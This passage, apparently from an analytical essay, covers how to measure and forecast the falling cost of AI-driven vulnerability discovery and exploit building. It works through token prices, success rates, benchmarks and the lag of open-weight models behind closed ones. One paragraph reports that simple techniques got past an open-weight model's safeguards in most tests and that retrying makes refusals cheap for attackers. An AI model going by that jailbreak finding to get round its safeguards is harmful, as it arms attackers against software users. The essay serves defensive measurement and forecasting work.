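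The fuzzing comparison is weaker than it looks, because a crash shows that a flaw is real, so fuzzing never produced a queue of doubtful reports as AI search has. Anthropic also has an interest in defenders winning by using AI, since it sells them search and repair tools. The table of 100 flaws still supports Anthropic's basic expectation, including the rough transition, but only for owners who fix well over half of the flaws they find.

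Cheaper discovery will therefore most likely make some software safer and other software less safe. Browsers and large cloud services should become safer, because they have paid engineers, search for vulnerabilities before release and can update their users automatically. Volunteer libraries, abandoned WordPress plugins and home routers that nobody updates lack these advantages, so cheaper discovery probably makes them less safe. Many secure products contain some of those libraries, so the two groups aren't fully separate.

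Cheap searches make it easier to test whether the supply of flaws is finite in practice. An owner can commission two independent searches of the same program and compare the results. If each finds 40 flaws and 16 are the same, the program has about 40 × 40 / 16, or 100, flaws. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will usually be too low, because easy flaws turn up in both searches and very hard ones in neither. But if an owner repeated the test with each new generation of models and the estimate kept falling, that would be good evidence for Holley's view.

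Anthropic could test this more directly by checking, whenever attackers are caught using a new zero-day, whether the flaw was already among its tens of thousands of unpatched findings. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of findings before it reveals their details, so outsiders could later verify the answer. If most of the zero-days were already on the list, faster fixing would have stopped those attacks, and money for maintainers would do more good than another scan. If few were, attackers are searching where defenders aren't, and clearing the backlog would do little to stop them.

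## How can the cost be tracked and forecast?

Cheaper discovery does less harm if the cost falls slowly, because maintainers and users need time to adapt. A single published cost doesn't show how fast the cost is falling. Measuring that rate requires repeated tests under the same rules, and forecasting it requires some understanding of why the cost changes.

### Three factors that multiply

Without tools and human checking, the expected cost per success has three factors:

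cost per success = price per token × tokens per run ÷ success probability

The table compares a hypothetical starting point with a year of steady progress and with a switch to a stronger, more expensive model:

| | Starting point | Steady progress | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Tokens per run | 4 million | 3 million | 8 million |
| Cost per run | $20 | $7.50 | $80 |
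| Success probability | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Cost per success | $400 | $37.50 | $100 |

With steady progress, the cost per success falls almost elevenfold because the three improvements multiply (2 × 1.33 × 4). With the stronger model, each run costs four times as much but succeeds 16 times as often, so the cost per success falls to a quarter of what it was.

A forecaster needs to project the factors separately because they have different limits. Prices can keep falling for many years. The success probability can't go above 100 percent, so if a model already succeeds half the time, a higher success rate can at most halve the cost.

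### How fast is each factor changing?

Epoch AI found that the price per token of models reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For models matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. The measurements cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The steepest falls came in the last year of that period, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue.

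*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) followed prices within tiers of the market and found that they fell much more slowly. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, or about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold declines per year. The two results are compatible because buyers within a tier get a better model each year for a somewhat lower price, while someone who needs only last year's ability can move to a cheaper tier.

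Because of this difference, a forecast that combines Epoch AI's rates with a rising success probability counts the same progress twice. A forecaster can instead assume either that the success probability stays the same and token prices fall at roughly Epoch AI's rates, or that the success probability rises and prices fall at roughly Du's.

Hardware alone would lower prices more slowly still. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, enough to cut the cost of a token by a third annually if nothing else changed. Performance per dollar changed little until mid-2024, then doubled as a new generation of chips took over. Prices for users can also change suddenly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to a summary in eChai Ventures' *AI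 agents*, a reading list for company founders.

Token use shows no such clear trend. The 200 CyberGym runs that Lu and Chen analysed used an average of 3.9 million tokens each, with a range of 1.0 million to 14.5 million depending on the agent and its add-ons. Stronger models can also work for longer. On ExploitBench, a test that asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Claude Mythos Preview's full run cost about $36,428 and GPT-5.5's about $3,075, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Mythos achieved full control of the engine for 21 flaws and GPT-5.5 for two. If those bills cover the runs that produced those successes, the cost per flaw was about $1,700 with Mythos and $1,500 with GPT-5.5. Tracking only the cost per success would then have shown almost no difference between the models, even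 though Mythos succeeded on about ten times as many flaws.

Some of the best evidence on price and tokens comes from comparisons in which the success probability is the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Ratio |
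|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro (about five months later) | $0.28 | 45 |

AISI also gives the cost of 100 million tokens on a practice network, which was $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek. Opus tokens therefore cost 1.8 times as much as GLM's and 71 times as much as DeepSeek's. If the same prices applied to the short tasks, GLM used about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek used about 60 percent more than Opus 4.5. These token estimates are rough, because providers charge less for text a model rereads and the two kinds of test involve different amounts of rereading. Still, nearly all of DeepSeek's cost advantage came from its lower token price.

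The same arithmetic can be applied to a leaderboard from the security company MindFort, which lists points, dollars and tokens for each model. Grok 4.6 earned 17 times as many points per dollar as GPT-5.6 Sol, because it earned about five times as many points per token and its tokens cost a third as much. Its successor, Grok 4.7, earned about half as many points per dollar as Grok 4.6. MindFort ran some models more often than others, so chance may explain part of these differences. In any case, a cost series should follow the cheapest model that works at each date, which isn't always the newest.

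Success probability has recently changed fastest of all on hard tasks. When Xiao and colleagues gave models 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.5 produced working proofs of concept for two, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and the comparison from June 2026, so the highest count rose sevenfold in about seven months. The next model can add at most the four remaining flaws, an increase of 29 percent.

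No published series multiplies all three factors for vulnerability discovery. In mathematics, researchers have measured the product directly as the expected cost of a correct answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on the MATH 500 benchmark and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a set of harder competition problems. The annual rate therefore varied almost eightfold between two tests in the same subject.

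### One Chrome flaw, tested three times

Xint has produced the closest thing to a price series for a single vulnerability by repeatedly testing whether generally available models could find a critical zero-day in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In the first test, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July 2026, a model found it for $43, and in September, one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint says the flaw was not in the models' training data.

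Xint dates the failure to May in one description and to "eight months ago" in another, which would be around January if counted back from September. The change from failing to find the flaw to finding it for $43 therefore took either two months or six. The failure also gives only a lower bound on the earlier cost. By the formula for unsolved tasks, $350 of failed attempts implies that a success cost at least about $117, so the fall to $43 could have been less than threefold or far larger.

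Xint's summary doesn't include the number of repeats or the hints that the models received. If the July and September costs each come from one successful run, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of success is 2.5 to 100 percent. The expected cost could then have been from $43 to $1,700 in July and from $4.24 to $170 in September. Those ranges overlap, so a lucky run in September and an unlucky one in July could account for much of the difference. Xint also tested seven models, and the cost of the cheapest success excludes what a buyer would have spent on the others before learning which one to use. Hints could have lowered the cost further.

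If the tenfold fall was real and continued at the same rate for a year, the cost would fall tenfold six more times, to about four millionths of a dollar. At 10 cents per million tokens, OpenAI's price for rereading stored text with GPT-6.1 Sol, that would pay for about 40 tokens, or roughly one sentence, which is too little for a model to find a flaw in a browser.

Such a steep fall is what one should expect when a flaw first comes within a model's reach. Suppose a run costs $4 throughout and only the success probability changes:

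| Success probability | Expected cost | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,000 | |
| 1% | $400 | 10-fold |
| 10% | $40 | 10-fold |
| 90% | $4.44 | 9-fold |
| 99% | $4.04 | 1.1-fold |

Once the model succeeds almost every time, only cheaper tokens or shorter runs can lower the cost further. Xint chose a flaw whose discovery cost fell steeply during 2026. A flaw that models already found easily in January would have shown a much smaller fall, and one that they still can't find would have shown none. The series is therefore good evidence that almost any individual could afford to find one serious flaw, but it doesn't reliably show how fast costs are falling in general. Xint sells automated security testing, which gives it a reason to choose a striking example, although to its credit it also published the failed attempt.

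### A fixed set of flaws, or live software?

An evaluator who wants a longer series of comparable costs can test every new model on the same flaws. But once those flaws are public, their descriptions and patches end up in the training data of later models, and a model that has memorized the answer needs few tokens to produce it. The cost will then fall even if the model is no better at finding new flaws.

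Keeping a test's contents secret helps prevent models from scoring well through memorisation. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) describes a test by the web-hosting company Vercel that uses 50 files from an open-source program, taken from just before its developers fixed many vulnerabilities. Human judges approved a list of 231 flaws. Vercel runs each model three times and publishes the median result, but keeps the program and the flaws secret. Ubl and Dodds argue that a model reciting memorised fixes would find nearly all the flaws, whereas the best model found 30.7 percent. This rules out wholesale memorisation, but models may still remember some of the fixes, which are public. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the list.

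Dividing Vercel's costs by the number of listed flaws found gives the last column:

| Model and reasoning effort | Cost | Listed flaws found | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, high | $0.18 | 2 | $0.09 |
| Grok 4.5, high | $5.60 | 30 | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | $17.95 | 49 | $0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | $31.96 | 57 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | $7.56 | 13 | $0.58 |
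| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | $55.98 | 71 | $0.79 |

The weakest model in the table has the lowest cost per flaw because it found only two and spent almost nothing. Opus 5 found more than four times as many flaws as Opus 4.8 at nearly the same cost per flaw, so that average would hide nearly all the progress between them. To make costs comparable, the evaluator has to hold the list fixed and also compare the cost of finding the same flaws, or the same share of them. With extra effort, GPT-5.6 Sol found 22 more flaws for another $38, or $1.73 for each additional flaw.

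Fixed test sets also become too easy as models improve. When Forescout, a security company, repeated a test of basic vulnerability research after a year, the share of models failing it had dropped from 55 percent to zero.

Searching live software prevents models from relying on memorised answers, since nobody knows the answers yet, and it is closer to what attackers do. But defenders keep fixing the easiest flaws, so the cost per finding can rise even as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview's first search of curl produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that earlier AI scanners had already found most of the vulnerabilities Mythos could have found. The cost per finding for curl would therefore have greatly understated the ability of Mythos, one of the strongest models available.

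Counts from live software are also hard to interpret when nobody publishes the spending behind them. Epoch AI found that the number of severe vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The jump coincided with Mythos Preview's release to partners, who also received up to $100 million in credits for using it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

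Evaluators can correct for the shrinking supply of easy flaws by keeping one model and scaffold unchanged as a reference and running it on the live software every year alongside the best new model. Suppose the reference's cost per finding rises from $400 in the first year to $1,000 in the second because the easy flaws are gone. Flaws have then become 2.5 times as expensive to find with the same tools. If the best model's cost rises from $200 to $300 over the same period, its cost in first-year terms is $300 ÷ 2.5, or $120. This adjusted cost is 40 percent lower than the year before, even though the raw cost rose by half.

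The reference model should be open-weight, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one. The correction will stop working when the reference model no longer finds any vulnerabilities, so the evaluator has to replace it before then and run the old and new models together for at least one year.

### A basket of flaws

The "basket of cyber goods" that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed can combine the two designs, neither of which is good enough alone. Statisticians who track consumer prices record the prices of the same list of goods repeatedly and replace a few goods at a time. An evaluator could do the same with tasks of varying difficulty, such as finding a simple mistake in a small plugin, finding a subtle flaw in a heavily searched library, and building a complete exploit.

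Most of the flaws should be secret. Software companies could supply flaws recently discovered in their own code before publishing the fixes, and the evaluator could retire each flaw once it becomes public. The evaluator could also limit leaks by using only flaws disclosed after a model's training ended. In their smart-contract tests, Xiao and colleagues counted contracts robbed after June 2025 for Opus 4.5 and after March 2025 for the other models. This set changes with every model, though, so successive sets need to share some flaws to keep the series comparable.

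Here is how the index might work with three levels:

| Level | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Year 2 ÷ year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple flaw in a plugin | $10 | $5 | 0.5 |
| Subtle flaw in a library | $400 | $50 | 0.125 |
| Complete exploit | Unsolved after $9,000 | $6,000 | Unknown |

The simplest fair average is the geometric mean of the ratios, which gives a halving the same weight at every level. For the two levels solved in both years, it is the square root of 0.5 × 0.125, or 0.25, so the index falls from 100 to 25. The expensive flaw dominates total cost, which falls from $410 to $55, so an index based on it would drop from 100 to 13. The exploit can't enter the index until year 3, because it has no first-year cost to compare. It belongs beside the index as a newly solved task, and readers may care about it more than the other two levels.

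The evaluator also needs to know how many flaws are solvable. When Epoch AI combined benchmarks, it assumed that models could exploit only 65 percent of the flaws in the ExploitGym benchmark, because its creators estimated that 60 to 70 percent allow the required attack. Without such a ceiling, spending on unsolvable flaws makes every model look expensive and hides how close the best models are to the limit.

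Every level needs the same rule for confirming success. Lu and Chen recorded whether each run crashed the program at all and whether the crash disappeared in the version that fixed the known flaw. Codex's success rate was 80 percent by the looser rule and 50 percent by the stricter one, which raises the expected cost per success from $2.68 to $4.29. An evaluator who switched from the looser rule to the stricter between years would record a 60 percent rise in cost even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

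The basket also needs enough successes. If successes are rare and independent, it takes about 16 at each date to distinguish a true halving in cost from chance with 95 percent confidence. That would cost about $800 a year for the $50 flaw and about $96,000 a year for the $6,000 exploit. Few evaluators will pay $96,000 a year for one level, so they should expect to detect only large changes in the cost of hard exploits.

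The basket's results should include tokens as well as dollars, as Irregular recommends. Xint's *What Does a Bug Actually Cost?*, a talk announcement from September 2026, adds useful measures for defenders, including the share of flaws found per dollar and per hour, the work of sorting the reports, and the cost of each additional bug.

### What can distort the series?

Token prices may not reflect the cost of computing. A company can sell tokens at a loss or give them away to win customers, then raise the price later. Attackers pay the subsidised price, so it is the right one for measuring present risk, but it may not last. Open-weight models provide a way to check the unsubsidised cost, because anyone can rent the hardware and measure what a run costs.

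Because some models are not available to everyone, cost can be plotted on separate lines for restricted, generally available and downloadable models. A single line for the best model would have included Mythos Preview in April 2026, when only selected partners could use it. Results also depend on the model version. Epoch AI attributes some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview to tests of an earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability and much weaker than the one partners received.

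Safeguards affect which models get tested and how much each success costs. Vercel's ranking omits Claude Fable 5, which declines security work, and Lu and Chen chose GPT-5.5 for Codex partly because it refused less often. A cost series built from such tests may therefore track the models that refuse least rather than the most capable ones. For attackers, weak safeguards add little to the cost. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past this open-weight model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. Even at 64 percent, an attacker who can retry needs only about 1.6 attempts on average, and a refusal costs much less than a full run. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

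A change in cost caused by a new scaffold can be mistaken for progress in models. Lu and Chen tested an add-on called PAgent, which shows the agent which parts of the program its test inputs reach. With Cybench's agent, PAgent cut the expected cost per success from $9.87 to $2.54. With EnIGMA, which used the same model, it raised the cost from $4.21 to $7.74. Each combination had only ten runs, but changes of this size could easily obscure the effect of a year's fall in token prices. An evaluator can track costs with a frozen scaffold to isolate progress in models, and separately with the best scaffold available to get closer to what a skilled attacker would pay.

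The last distortion comes from publishing only successes. Suppose 20 teams each make one $50 attempt at a flaw that a model finds 5 percent of the time. On average, one team succeeds and announces that the flaw cost $50, but the true cost is the $1,000 that all 20 teams spent. A year later the model succeeds half the time, so ten teams announce a cost of $50, and the true cost is $100 per success. The published cost has stayed at $50 while the true cost has fallen tenfold. Selective publication makes AI look cheaper than it is and can hide how fast it is improving.

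### Ahead of the trend and behind the frontier

Epoch AI has published the most careful trend for AI's hacking ability, but it doesn't measure cost. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into one index. The best scores rose along a roughly straight line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

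Epoch AI did not extend this result to discovery. In June 2026, the best models scored near the maximum on every public benchmark it knew of for finding flaws in source code. It thought Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which would lower the cost of human checking even if the search cost the same.

The result also shows how wrong a forecast from a good trend can be. Extending the line in March 2026 would have put Mythos's ability in about November. If the cost of an exploit falls sixfold a year, a jump of seven months is equivalent to a sudden threefold fall in cost, and the interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to falls of between 1.6-fold and 7-fold. This conversion is rough, because a model that jumps ahead in ability can also cost more per token or run for longer, as Mythos did on ExploitBench.

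A low cost matters most once it is available to everyone. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) applied Epoch AI's index to downloadable models in October. The best of them, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that open models had not yet had to match the jumps of April 2026, so the longer lag in October could mean that they were struggling to keep up. However, the two estimates differ only slightly and come from different tests.

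Estimates of the general lag between open and closed models are shorter than the lag in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for the first part of 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December. A forecast based on the general lag would therefore date the spread of hacking ability two to four months too early.

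Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues write that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Lee and Barry's estimate is more cautious, because it refers to a time six to seven months before GLM-5.3, when Mythos Preview had not yet been released. Both could be right, since GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos can, but may do so less often or for fewer flaws. For a cost forecast, the gap in success probability matters as much as the date of the first success.

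*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in the source code but had not yet reached users, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Claude Opus 4.6's two crude Firefox exploits had cost about $2,000 each early in the year. The two costs show that a downloadable model reached the same order of cost within a year, but they don't give a rate of decline because only GLM-5.3 started from a fix.

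### Forecasting with ranges

The three factors can turn a measured cost into a forecast. Suppose an exploit costs $1,000 per success and the model succeeds in 25 percent of runs. A forecaster might give each factor a low, central and high estimate for the following year:

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token price | Falls 1.5-fold | Falls 3-fold | Falls 6-fold |
| Tokens per run | Double | Stay the same | Halve |
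| Success probability | Stays at 25% | Rises to 50% | Rises to 100% |
| Cost per success | $1,333 | $167 | $21 |

The low estimate for prices is close to what better chips alone would provide. The range for tokens allows for better scaffolds and for stronger models that work longer. These figures are illustrative, and a forecaster with a few years of data from a basket should replace them with measured rates.

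The $1,333 and $21 at the bottom are too extreme, because they assume all three factors go the same way at once. Each factor's range extends a factor of two either side of its centre. If the factors vary independently, the combined range extends by a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3, which gives $50 to $550 around the central $167. If each factor's range had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value, the combined range has roughly the same chance. But the factors aren't independent. Stronger models often succeed more and have higher prices, which narrows the range, while a breakthrough that improves everything at once would widen it.

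The starting cost is uncertain too. If it is estimated from only two successes, the top of its 80 percent interval is about ten times the bottom, which is nearly as wide a range as that of the whole forecast. A forecaster can narrow this range by paying for more runs, but that won't reduce the uncertainty about next year's prices.

Governments and companies may want a date instead, such as when the exploit will cost less than $100. If the cost falls sixfold per year, the central estimate, that will take about 15 months. It would take nine months at the fastest rate in the range and almost four years at the slowest. A long delay is therefore possible, but a jump like Mythos Preview's could still bring the date forward by several months. A company that needs a year to prepare its safeguards should plan for the early end of the range.

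Adding the lag of six to seven months to a forecast for closed models gives an estimate of when anyone could do the same with a downloaded model. The price may also be lower by then, since open models in AISI's comparisons cost 2.5 to 45 times less per task than the closed models they had caught up with. At those ratios, an exploit that costs $1,000 with a closed model today could cost between $22 and $400 with an open one in the middle of 2027. But AISI compared only tasks that both models solved every time, and an open model may need many attempts at a task it has only just become able to do. GLM-5.3 cost $1,000 per Firefox exploit, which suggests that hard tasks will be nearer the top of that range, or above it.

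Forecasters should publish 80 percent ranges for the cost before each round of tests, then record whether the actual cost fell inside them. If more than one cost in five falls outside its range over several years, the ranges are too narrow.
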